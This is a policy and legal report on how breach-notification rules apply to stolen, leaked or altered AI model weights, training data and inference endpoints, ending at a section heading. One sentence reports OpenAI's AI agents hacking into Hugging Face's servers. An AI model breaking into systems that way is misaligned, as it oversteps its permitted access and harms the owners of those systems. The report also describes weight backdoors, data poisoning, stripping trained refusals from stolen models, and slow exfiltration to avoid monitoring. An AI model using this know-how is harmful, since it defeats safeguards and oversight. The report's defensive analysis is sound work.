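# Security incidents involving AI model weights, training data and inference APIs: what counts as exposure and what must be reported

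## What breach-notification rules were built to protect

Breach-notification laws require organisations to report security failures. California enacted the first in the United States in 2002, every other state has since followed, and the European Union adopted a general one in 2016. The drafters wanted to protect records about people, such as card numbers, medical files and passwords. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) hold such records too, but an attacker may want something else, such as the model itself, its training data, or use of the service that runs it.

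### Weights, training data and inference endpoints

Training an AI model adjusts a very long list of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs match the training examples. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who has those files, the matching code and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer. Developers of closed models keep the weights secret, though they often store them on a cloud company's servers. Developers of open-weight models publish the files for anyone to download, so those weights are not secret.

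Training data is the text, images, code and recorded human judgements that the model learns from. More people hold it than hold the weights. The developer has a copy, and the firms that sold or labelled parts of it may have copies too. Much of the original material is also still on public websites, where someone can alter it before the next developer collects it.

An inference API, or inference endpoint, is a network service that lets customers send inputs to a model and receive outputs without having its weights. The model's developer or a cloud company runs it. Each customer has an account and a secret key, and the operator often logs what customers send.

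Security specialists describe damage to any of these assets as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Section 3552 of the US Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, on govinfo, defines these terms for federal agencies' information security. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, so copying weights without permission breaches it. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, so planting false records in a training set breaches it. Availability means timely and reliable access, which customers lose when someone floods an endpoint with traffic.

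The same section defines an "incident" in two ways. An occurrence qualifies if it actually or imminently jeopardises one of the three properties without lawful authority. It also qualifies if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable-use policies. This definition readily covers AI assets. Confidentiality expressly extends to proprietary information as well as personal privacy, and a customer's misuse of an endpoint against its terms meets the second test even if the customer did not break into any system. But the definition belongs to a law about government agencies and does not by itself require a private developer to notify anyone.

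The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adapted this language for its first practice exercise on AI incidents. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, the exercise covered threats to the three properties of an AI system, but only if the incident was "significant enough to cause disruption to the system's behavior" and required intervention. Read literally, that condition excludes a theft of weights that leaves the model working as before.

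### Two meanings of "disclosure"

Lawyers and engineers use "disclosure" to mean both a leak and the announcement of it. California's breach statute, section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, uses both senses. In the version that GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025) reprints, a business "shall disclose" a breach to the people concerned, while an employee's good-faith acquisition of personal information is not a breach as long as no "further unauthorized disclosure" follows.

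This report uses "exposure", a clearer word than "leak", to mean that an asset becomes available to someone not entitled to it, whether by theft, leak or mistake. The verb for announcing an exposure depends on the audience. A company reports to an authority, notifies affected people or companies, and publishes to everyone. Statutes use these verbs differently. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a company "notifies" the authority and "communicates" with the people affected.

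### The six elements of a notification duty

Any duty to report or notify has six elements: a protected asset, an event that affects it, a threshold of seriousness, a deadline, a recipient and required contents. The GDPR contains two such duties. Article 33 requires notice to the authority, and *Article 34 Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject* requires notice to the data subject, meaning the person the data describe.

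| Element | GDPR, Article 33 | GDPR, Article 34 | California, section 1798.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected asset | Personal data | Personal data | A name with a listed item (such as a Social Security number or medical information), or a login with its password |
| Event | Security breach leading to destruction, loss, alteration, or unauthorised disclosure or access | The same | Unauthorised acquisition, known or reasonably believed |
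| Threshold | Any risk to people's rights and freedoms, unless unlikely | Likely high risk | None |
| Clock | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible | Without undue delay | 30 calendar days from discovery or notification |
| Recipient | Supervisory authority | The people concerned | California residents concerned; also the Attorney General if more than 500 |
| Contents | Nature of the breach, approximate numbers of people and records, contact point, likely consequences, countermeasures | Nature, contact point, consequences and countermeasures, in plain language | What happened and when, types of information, contact details, and credit agencies' details where identity numbers leaked |

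The first three elements make up the trigger, meaning the facts that must be present before a duty arises. Europe defines the event more broadly than California. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data-protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) sort personal data breaches by the same three properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A hospital that temporarily loses access to critical patient files may have to report, even if no outsider has read them. In California somebody must have acquired the data, so an intruder who corrupts a database without copying anything does not trigger the duty. But California has no harm threshold, according to the law firm DWT's *California* summary. A business there cannot withhold notice because the risk looks small, although Article 33 of the GDPR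 allows this if the judgement is sound.

Article 34 excuses a company from telling individuals about a breach if protective measures such as encryption have made the data unintelligible to whoever took it. California requires notice for encrypted information only when the thief also has, or probably has, the key.

Both laws also cover the common case in which one company holds another's data. Under the GDPR, the controller is the company that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a company that handles the data on its behalf. A processor must tell the controller of a breach without undue delay, and the EDPB says the processor need not assess the risk first. California requires a business that maintains data it does not own to tell the owner immediately after discovering a breach. An AI company that runs a model for a bank may well be the bank's processor. If it is,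 and the bank's prompts leak, Article 33 requires the AI company to notify the bank, and the bank decides whether to report.

The European reporting threshold and deadline may change. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states' governments had agreed a negotiating position on simpler data-protection and cyber-reporting rules. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would require a report to the authority only where a high risk is likely, with a deadline of 96 hours. The two GDPR duties would then share one threshold, and the authority would no longer receive reports of breaches that pose an ordinary risk. According to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the Council also prefers a national entry point for incident reports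 in each member state to the single European one that the Commission proposed. None of this is law yet. In late November Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that negotiations were still waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its position.

### Occurrence, detection, determination, notification

To apply a 72-hour deadline, a company has to know what starts it. Occurrence is when security fails. Detection is when the first sign of the failure appears, such as an alert or a ransom note. Determination is when the company concludes that an event the law covers has taken place. Notification is when the company tells whoever it must tell.

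The GDPR's clock starts when the controller becomes "aware" of a breach, which the EDPB interprets as having a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. The clock therefore starts when the company determines that a breach has occurred, though the standard for that determination is low. A company that detects an intrusion may take a short time to check its systems, and it does not count as aware while it checks. It must start checking promptly. If it delays and a breach turns out to have occurred, the authority may treat the delay as a failure to notify. Article 33 lets the company supply information in phases, so it can report before it knows everything.

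California's notification deadline runs from "discovery or notification" of the breach, where notification means that somebody else has told the business. DWT says it runs from "determination". The difference can matter because the statute lets a business delay the notice to establish the breach's scope, which implies that this work happens after the deadline has started to run. Once a business has notified more than 500 residents, it has 15 days to send the Attorney General a sample of the notice. Businesses have had to send this sample since 2012, but according to the law firm Pillsbury there was no deadline for it before the recent amendment.

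Suppose an intruder copies customer records on 1 March, an alert goes off on 20 April, and on 22 April the company's engineers confirm what the intruder took. The company must report the breach to a European authority by 25 April. It must notify Californian customers by 20 May if the alert counts as discovery, or by 22 May if the confirmation does. If it writes to them on 20 May, it must send the Attorney General a copy by 4 June. No deadline runs from the theft on 1 March, so a company that never detects a theft never has to report it, although under the GDPR it may have broken a separate duty to keep its data secure and be able to notice breaches.

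### Why the rules fit AI assets badly

The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), which created California's notification duty, are about identity theft. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department received 1,932 cases in 2000, up 108 percent in a year. Victims "must act quickly to minimize the damage", which they cannot do unless they know about the theft. Two decades later, the EDPB gives much the same reason for telling individuals, and adds that a company that reports to the authority can get advice on whether individuals need to know. This design is sensible for leaked customer records, but it depends on assumptions about what has leaked and whom the leak will hurt.

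Breach-notification rules were built to protect personal data. California's 2002 list had three entries: Social Security numbers, driving-licence or state identity-card numbers, and financial account numbers with their access codes. The Legislature has since added medical, health-insurance, biometric and genetic information, number-plate records and account logins, among others. Every addition concerns a particular person. A weights file contains numbers, and nobody can look up a name in it. Attackers can sometimes recover training passages from a model, but whether the model therefore contains personal data is disputed. Gold (2026), in *A new day has dawned*, a cybersecurity lawyer's commentary for Reuters Legal News, concludes that an attacker who extracts weights has not touched anyone's Social Security number or account details, so the usual trigger for notification is missing.

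Training data and inference API logs are closer than model weights to what the drafters of breach-notification rules had in mind. Training sets may contain names and addresses in plain text, and the logs contain whatever customers typed. If an intruder copies both a customer database and a set of weights, the company may have to tell its customers about the database. The loss of the weights may be more dangerous, but neither the GDPR's breach articles nor California's statute would require the company to mention it.

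A second assumption is that the company can identify the victims, because they are the people in its records. Both laws allow for victims who are hard to reach. Article 34 permits a public announcement where individual messages would take disproportionate effort, and California permits substitute notice through email, the company's website and statewide media. But these victims are still people whose data the company held. Someone deceived by a fraudster using a stolen model may never have dealt with the model's developer, and no one could have identified that person at the time of the theft.

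The California statute addresses what victims can do after receiving a notice. A notice about a stolen login may direct people to change their passwords and security questions. If the business was the source of a breach that exposed Social Security or identity-document numbers, any identity-theft services it offers must be free for at least 12 months. When model weights are copied, the developer cannot recall the files or change the numbers in somebody else's copy, and members of the public have nothing to reset. (A stolen endpoint key is different, since its owner can cancel and replace it, much like a password.) Notifying a government agency or another developer might still help them prepare for what the thief could do with the model. That purpose differs from the Legislature's in 2002 and would call for different recipients and contents.

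Article 33 also assumes that a company can count the damage, since the report should give approximate numbers of people and records. Gold points out that a poisoned model may produce faulty decisions about thousands of people even though no record has leaked, and that the only evidence may be slight statistical shifts in its outputs, which are hard to tell from normal drift. The company may then struggle to say when it became reasonably certain of an incident. This argument works well for poisoning and for slow extraction through an endpoint, but it is weaker for the theft of a weights file from a server, where investigators can check the same access records and transfer logs as in any other file theft.

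Gold also overstates the gap in European law, because the GDPR does not require data to be acquired for a breach to occur. He groups Article 33 with American statutes that require an "acquired" record, and gives the example of a poisoned credit-scoring model that misjudges one demographic group. If the attacker poisoned the model by altering records about real borrowers, that looks like an integrity breach of personal data, and the lender may have to report it. The case is much harder to fit within the GDPR's definition of a breach if the attacker added invented borrowers instead.

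The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has raised a related concern about incident response. In a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants, it warns that response procedures designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. NIST plans to revise its core guidance and may add a part on misuse and malfunction, alongside separate principles for agents that act outside their assigned task. It has set no deadlines. The plan is mainly about how responders should work, so it only indirectly supports the argument that notification duties are too narrow.

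### The comparison with trade secrets and source code

Companies have long been losing source code, chip designs and chemical formulas. Like model weights, these files usually contain no personal records and cannot be recalled once copied. State breach statutes do not require a company to announce such a loss, and few people regard this as a scandal. One might conclude that weights are another valuable secret, which their owner can protect with locks, contracts and lawsuits.

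I think the comparison is right about the asset and the remedy, and it shows that the gap in the statutes is older than AI.

Gold notes that weights may qualify as trade secrets. But if somebody approximates a model through queries, its owner would have to prove that the approximation derives substantially from the original.

The comparison with trade secrets is weaker when it comes to who gets hurt. When a rival steals a formula, the main loser is the company that owned it, which already knows about the theft and has every reason to respond. Someone who steals a capable model can immediately use it against third parties, and can try to remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. Stolen source code sometimes poses a similar risk, since attackers can search it for flaws and exploit them against the product's users. The difference is therefore one of degree and depends on what the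 stolen model can do. The trade-secret analogy is close to complete for a small model that recommends films, but if a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, most of the potential victims are outsiders, and a lawsuit between the developer and the thief does little for them.

Trade-secret law is also of little use when an attacker poisons training data, because the attacker has added something and may not have taken anything. Even where the law applies, it lets the owner sue the thief but does not require the owner to tell anyone about the theft. Owners have good reason to keep a theft quiet if they hope to protect what remains of the secret or avoid alarming customers and investors.

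## Stolen, leaked and altered model weights

A law that covers only the "theft" of a model's weights misses other events that matter to the developer and to the people a misused model might harm. For example, an attacker can damage the weights without stealing them, or the developer can leak them by accident.

### Access, copying, alteration and accident

Someone has unauthorised access to weights when they can read or run them without permission, whether or not they copy them. In research presented in 2024, a team from the security firm Wiz broke into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, three services that host other companies' models. According to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), the team reached millions of confidential models, datasets and pieces of code, then reported the flaws to each provider. The researchers meant no harm,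 but for a time outsiders could open customers' private models.

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of the holder's systems. The boundary of those systems is not always obvious, because many developers rent their storage. An attacker can copy a file from the developer's cloud account to another account with the same cloud company. A sensible definition would count this as exfiltration even if the file never leaves the data centre, because the developer has lost control of it.

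Modification means changing the weights where they are. An attacker might do this to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is in the input. This requires permission to write to the file, and the attacker need not take anything away. (Poisoning the training data can have a similar effect without touching the file.)

An accidental release involves no intruder. In March 2026, a default setting in Anthropic's content management system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The documents included drafts about an unreleased model, but not the model itself. The same mistake with a folder of weights would expose the model, and people could download it without breaking into anything.

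Attempted theft is the hardest of these events to define, because automated scans probe every company's servers all day. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran drafted in June, would require reports of certain events from developers whose models the Secretary of Commerce designates as risky. An attempted theft would count only if the developer reasonably assesses that it had a "credible prospect" of success. This test excludes a random password guess but includes an intruder whom staff catch on the weights server. It also leaves the judgement to the developer, which may be inclined to overestimate its own defences.

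The bill lists unauthorised access to model weights, theft of them, attempts at either, and evidence that somebody has exfiltrated or "materially compromised" them. It does not mention accidental release or modification, so both would have to count as "materially compromised", which the bill does not define. A folder of weights left open for a week without anyone finding it might qualify as a near-miss, because the bill also covers serious incidents that were likely and that only luck prevented.

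Rivals can also approximate a model by sending it many queries and training their own model on the answers. US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Nobody copies the weights file, so this is a misuse of the inference endpoint.

### What counts as "weights"

Lawmakers have defined weights in two ways. California's frontier AI law of 2025 defines a model weight as a single numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used much the same wording. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines "model weights" in relation to the whole model, as the parameters, numerical values or other internal artefacts "sufficient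 to reproduce, substantially reproduce, or enable the operational use of the model". Because the bill's definition depends on what someone could do with the material, it can lead to a different result from California's when a thief takes something other than a complete, finished model.

Quantising a model means rounding its weights to fewer bits each, which shrinks the file but somewhat reduces the model's quality. The rounded numbers are not quite the ones that training produced, so a lawyer could argue that a quantised copy falls outside California's wording. The argument is weak, since each rounded number does the same job as the original. The bill clearly covers a quantised copy, because the copy runs.

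A checkpoint is a snapshot that developers save during training in case the run fails. One from the last days of training will substantially reproduce the finished model, while one from the first week may be close to useless unless the thief can afford to continue the training. A checkpoint that has most of the model's abilities but was saved before the developer trained in any safeguards may be more dangerous than the finished model. The bill covers such a checkpoint only if the Secretary's designation of a model extends to unfinished versions, and the text is unclear on whether it does.

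Companies often customise a model with an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a much larger base model. An adapter works only with its base, so a thief who steals one can run the customised model if the base is free to download, but has very little if the base is secret. "Sufficient" in the bill should therefore mean sufficient together with whatever is publicly available, although the bill does not include that wording. Under California's test, the numbers in an adapter appear to count as weights whether or not the base is public, as long as they belong to a frontier model.

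Neither definition handles fragments well. California's is plainly too broad because it counts a single number as a model weight, so a researcher who prints a hundred of them in a paper has published model weights. The bill's definition is too narrow to cover a thief who takes a tenth of the file each week, because no single week's portion is enough to reproduce the model. The bill's clause on attempts helps, since an intruder who has a tenth of the file and still has access has a credible prospect of getting the rest.

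Training code without weights generally falls outside both definitions. In a study of how to secure weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) explained that re-creating weights from code also requires the training data and an enormous amount of computing, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Stolen code is therefore of little use to a criminal with one server, but it could be very useful to a rival company or a government that can pay for the training run. RAND also points out that a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take out of the building.

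### What possession gives a thief

To use stolen weights, a thief also needs the matching code and some computing power, but neither is much of an obstacle. According to RAND, a thief without the code may be able to infer the model's architecture from the structure of the weights. The thief doesn't have to pay for training, which is the expensive part, and RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to run a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

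When customers use a model through an inference endpoint, the developer can screen requests, keep logs and close accounts. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. A stolen copy runs on the thief's own machines and sends nothing back to the developer.

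Some safeguards are part of the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. A stolen copy includes these safeguards, but they probably won't last long, because whoever holds the weights can retrain the model or edit out the refusals, which practitioners call "abliteration". Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". He was talking about models that companies publish on purpose, but the reasoning applies equally to stolen ones. The developer also cannot recall the stolen copy, so any flaw it later fixes in its own version will remain in the thief's.

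The harm from stolen weights depends on what models the thief could have downloaded for free. The Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight model Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them at certain tasks. If that is right, a criminal gains almost nothing by stealing a middling closed model. RAND likewise treats the availability of comparable models as one factor in deciding how much protection a model needs. Not every theft is therefore an emergency, but the theft of a developer's newest model remains a serious concern because that model may have abilities that no public model can match for months.

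### What logs can prove

After a break-in, the developer has to work out whether the intruder took the weights. Their size helps, because dividing it by the speed of the connection gives the shortest time in which a thief could copy them. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) at 16 bits per parameter, or 0.5 terabytes (4 trillion bits) at 4 bits per parameter.

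| Copy | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 2 TB | 44 hours | 27 minutes |
| 4 bits per parameter | 0.5 TB | 11 hours | 7 minutes |

RAND counts size among the reasons why copying a frontier model is relatively easy to monitor or prevent. A service that answers questions in text sends out little data, so half a terabyte leaving in seven minutes ought to stand out, although an intruder on a connection that fast could finish before anyone reads the first alert. A thief can also avoid the spike by copying slowly. Spread over 30 days, the 4-bit copy needs only about 1.5 megabits per second, less than a typical video stream.

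Suppose an intruder controlled the weights server for ten days, and the company finds no large transfer in its logs. If it kept traffic records for only the last three days, or never recorded transfers to other accounts with its cloud provider, the logs might not show a transfer even if the intruder copied all the weights. The company could truthfully announce that it has "no evidence of exfiltration", but that would do little to show that the weights weren't stolen.

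Suppose instead that the company had meters on every route out of the server, that the intruder could not tamper with them, and that they recorded 40 gigabytes in total over the ten days. The smaller of the two copies is 500 gigabytes, so this is evidence of no exfiltration, at least of the whole model. Forty gigabytes could still hold 8 percent of the 4-bit copy, or a good-sized adapter. A physical limit on the connection would be better evidence because it does not depend on anyone's records. A link limited to 1 megabit per second can carry at most 108 gigabytes in ten days. RAND recommends such limits among the longer-term measures against the most capable attackers.

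A clean log search is stronger evidence against theft when the logs would have revealed a larger share of thefts. Suppose investigators start with a 20 percent suspicion that the intruder took the weights, and assume that the logs never show a theft that did not happen. If the logs would have revealed half of all thefts, a clean search lowers the suspicion to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11 percent. If they would have revealed 99 percent of thefts, it falls to about 0.25 percent. Because the company would report "nothing in the logs" in both cases, a regulator who receives such a report should ask which routes the company was recording, and for how long.

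### Leaks and intrusions from 2023 to 2026

RAND wrote in 2024 that there had been at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. The clear case was Meta's LLaMA. Meta announced the model in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The leak didn't require a break-in at Meta, because many people outside the company already had legitimate copies. It became public without Meta having to disclose it, since anyone could see the link and the press was covering it within days.

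The arguable case was a model from the French company Mistral, which appeared online under another name in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, publicly confirmed on 31 January that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described the file as a quantised copy of an old model, so one of the two best-known leaks involved a kind of copy that a carelessly worded definition might leave out. In both cases the weights got out through someone the developer had trusted with them. A definition of exfiltration therefore has to cover licensed recipients' systems as well as the developer's own.

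The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models, so the intrusion did not reach any weights. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The first reason follows the logic of breach-notification law, but the decision meant that the public learned of the intrusion from the *Times* more than a year after it happened.

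On 6 October 2026, Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and customises models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It began notifying customers the next day, according to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). Its first public bulletin, on 9 October, gave no sign that model data had leaked (杨, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, 2026). On 7 November, Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) still reported the company's position that it had found no evidence of access to models or training data. Two days later, Fireworks said that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts.

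Fireworks' first statement may have been correct when the company made it. A second intrusion occurred on 24 October, through an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) ties the incomplete models to the early-October breach, which would mean that the first investigation missed them. 林 and 杨 write that the second intrusion widened the damage to customer data, but neither clearly links the weights to one date. Either way, customers who relied on the October bulletin had the wrong information for a month.

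"Incomplete models" is ambiguous too. 林's Chinese phrase suggests weights with parts missing, while 杨's suggests models that had not finished training. Under the House bill's definition, the first would be fragments and the second checkpoints, which might be close to usable. The reports also differ on what the attackers did. 林 describes unauthorised access to weights, whereas Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, writes that criminals stole "AI-specific data" without mentioning weights. So Fireworks has confirmed an exposure of weights, but these accounts do not show that a complete model was stolen, let alone one of the most capable.

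Fireworks told law enforcement as well as its customers. One customer, the software company Notion, says it heard about the incident on 2 November, nine days after the second intrusion, and learned on 6 November that the attackers might have reached customer data. Greig reports that Notion then published its own notice. A company that keeps a customised model on another company's servers may lose the most when an intruder copies it, and it depends on the host to tell it about the copying.

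### RAND's security levels and later work

RAND's 2024 study drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies. It defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system at each level could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 covers professional opportunists, and level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers routine operations by the world's most capable state hackers, and level 5 covers their highest-priority operations.

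In 2024 RAND judged it infeasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and thought the necessary measures might take around five years to develop. It also listed more urgent steps, most of which a company could take within about a year. These included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hardening the interfaces through which staff and software use the model. Companies had not yet fully implemented these steps. These findings describe the industry in 2024 and should not be used to judge any developer's security today.

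In RAND's next major report on the subject, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) considered how to make companies act. They studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketched three for AI: mandatory government standards, authorisation for companies that want to sell to federal agencies, and certification by an industry body. All three include incident reporting. In their view, only mandatory standards would offer a high level of security, including against states, but they would also burden companies the most. A fourth option, self-regulation with some government help, would improve security only in places. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, since nobody has yet tried any of the three systems on AI developers.

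Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly write that the most advanced American models are vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, and that even developing the option to secure some weights against states could take years. They are not alleging here that such a theft has happened. The Fireworks case suggests that states are not the only threat. The company blamed the first intrusion on a financially motivated criminal group, and the second came through a supplier. Attackers have more targets when more companies hold copies of the weights.

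### Open weights can be altered but not stolen

Open weights are already public, so they cannot be stolen. RAND excludes open models from its study because it sees no remaining value in securing specific copies. Someone who breaches the licence may owe the developer money, but the breach does not expose the weights. A company's private adapter for an open model can still be stolen or leaked, because the company has not published it.

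A popular open model may need more protection against tampering than a secret one, because if an attacker replaces the file on a public repository, everyone who downloads it afterwards gets the altered version. The alteration might be a backdoor in the weights or an ordinary malicious program, since some model file formats can contain code that runs when the file is opened. The Wiz researchers got into the hosting services partly by uploading malicious models, according to TechTarget. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a model repository, CBS News reports. After any such break-in, the repository needs to know whether the intruder altered its models.

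Tampering is much easier to rule out than exfiltration. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so investigators depend on traffic records. Tampering changes the file, so a developer can check for it with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the weights does. If the current hash matches the one from the day of release, nobody has altered the file since then, even if the logs are missing or unreliable. The developer must keep the reference hash somewhere the intruder could not reach. But the hashes will still match if the weights already contained a backdoor at release because someone had poisoned the training data.

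## Leaked training data and data that can be recovered from a model

Training data can leak in two ways. Someone can copy the files from the developer or a supplier, which is close to an ordinary data breach because investigators can open the same files and see whose names are in them. Someone can also recover passages from the finished model, even if the original files are safe or the developer has deleted them. In that case, regulators disagree about whether the model held any personal data to begin with.

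### Datasets left open or taken from a supplier

Microsoft's AI researchers published open-source training data for image recognition on GitHub. The download link should have opened one set of files but opened the whole storage account from July 2020 until Microsoft fixed it in 2023, according to iTnews' *Token error left Microsoft data exposed*. The account held 38 terabytes of private material, including backups of two employees' workstations, passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. Wiz told Microsoft on 22 June 2023, The Record reports, and Microsoft told the public in September. Microsoft said that no customer data was exposed and, Fortune (2023) reports, that customers did not need to do anything.

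Microsoft had meant to publish only the training data in the account, but ordinary office data stored beside it leaked. Microsoft's assurance covered only customers, whereas the messages came from hundreds of employees, whose personal data the GDPR also protects. In California, the duty to report would depend on whether anybody had acquired the data, which is hard to judge after three years without complete access logs.

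The most serious supplier breach of 2026 hit Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. In late March, attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that the malicious versions were available for roughly 40 minutes. The intruders may have had access to Mercor's files for much longer, since stolen passwords and keys work until someone replaces them.

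The thieves reportedly took four terabytes of data from Mercor. It reportedly included database records, source code and videos of conversations between Mercor's AI systems and its contractors (Alger, *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic*, 2026). By 23 April, contractors had filed at least seven class actions alleging that the breach exposed job interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor called the claims speculative.

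The Mercor breach also put at risk the methods its customers use to train their models, which The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes as possibly the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still described Meta as a lost customer in July. OpenAI kept working with Mercor but began checking whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. State breach laws cover the contractors' identity numbers and biometric data but not an AI developer's instructions to annotators, so the developer needs a contract that requires notice if those instructions are stolen.

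Mercor confirmed the attack to employees and the press on 31 March. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that it promised to communicate with customers and contractors directly "as appropriate". On 9 April a law firm seeking clients complained, in Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026), that Mercor had not reported to state attorneys general. California's deadline had not passed by then. Even counted from 27 March, the date the firm gives for the attack on LiteLLM, the 30 days for notifying residents ran until 26 April, and the Attorney General's copy is due up to 15 days after residents are notified. ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor had not published the number of people affected as of 23 April. The press figure of more than 40,000 came from one of the class actions.

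### How researchers measure memorisation

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Memorisation means training has made the model give an unusually high probability to a particular passage. Extraction is narrower because someone must obtain the passage by prompting the model.

The standard test of whether training data can be recovered from a model takes 100 tokens of known training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Extracting books from production language models*). Models usually choose among likely tokens at random, so a passage that doesn't appear on the first try may appear on the tenth. Rather than rely on a single try, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the passage's tokens to calculate how likely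 the model is to produce it (2025, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*). If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90 percent, the whole passage has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. They count a passage as extracted if its probability is 0.1 percent or more, which means it should appear at least about once in a thousand tries on average.

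A model can also produce a training passage without having memorised it if the wording is predictable, as "thank you for your letter of" is in business correspondence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, correct for this by running the same test on text that the model cannot have seen. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and 5,000 similar passages from entries dated after its training data ended. When the model had to complete only 10 tokens, it succeeded on 7.54 percent of the training passages and 1.84 percent of the later ones (the false-positive rate), so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was not memorisation. With 50 tokens the figures were 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent. This matters for personal data because names, addresses and diagnoses are short, and a model's completing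 "Anna Schmidt, Hamburg" does not prove that any Anna Schmidt was in its training data.

The same study distinguishes what a model has memorised from what a user could realistically extract. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent would appear word for word within 100,000 queries. The least probable of the memorised passages would take about 3 × 10^21 queries, which at a thousand queries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

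Someone who has a model's weights can measure the probability the model assigns to any passage by running the model over it once, without waiting for the model to generate it. This only tests text they have already guessed. For example, a thief who suspects that a certain patient has a certain illness could write one sentence saying so and another saying the opposite, then compare their probabilities, which is harder through an endpoint that returns only text. The comparison would still need controls, because one sentence may score higher just for having more natural wording.

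### What researchers have recovered

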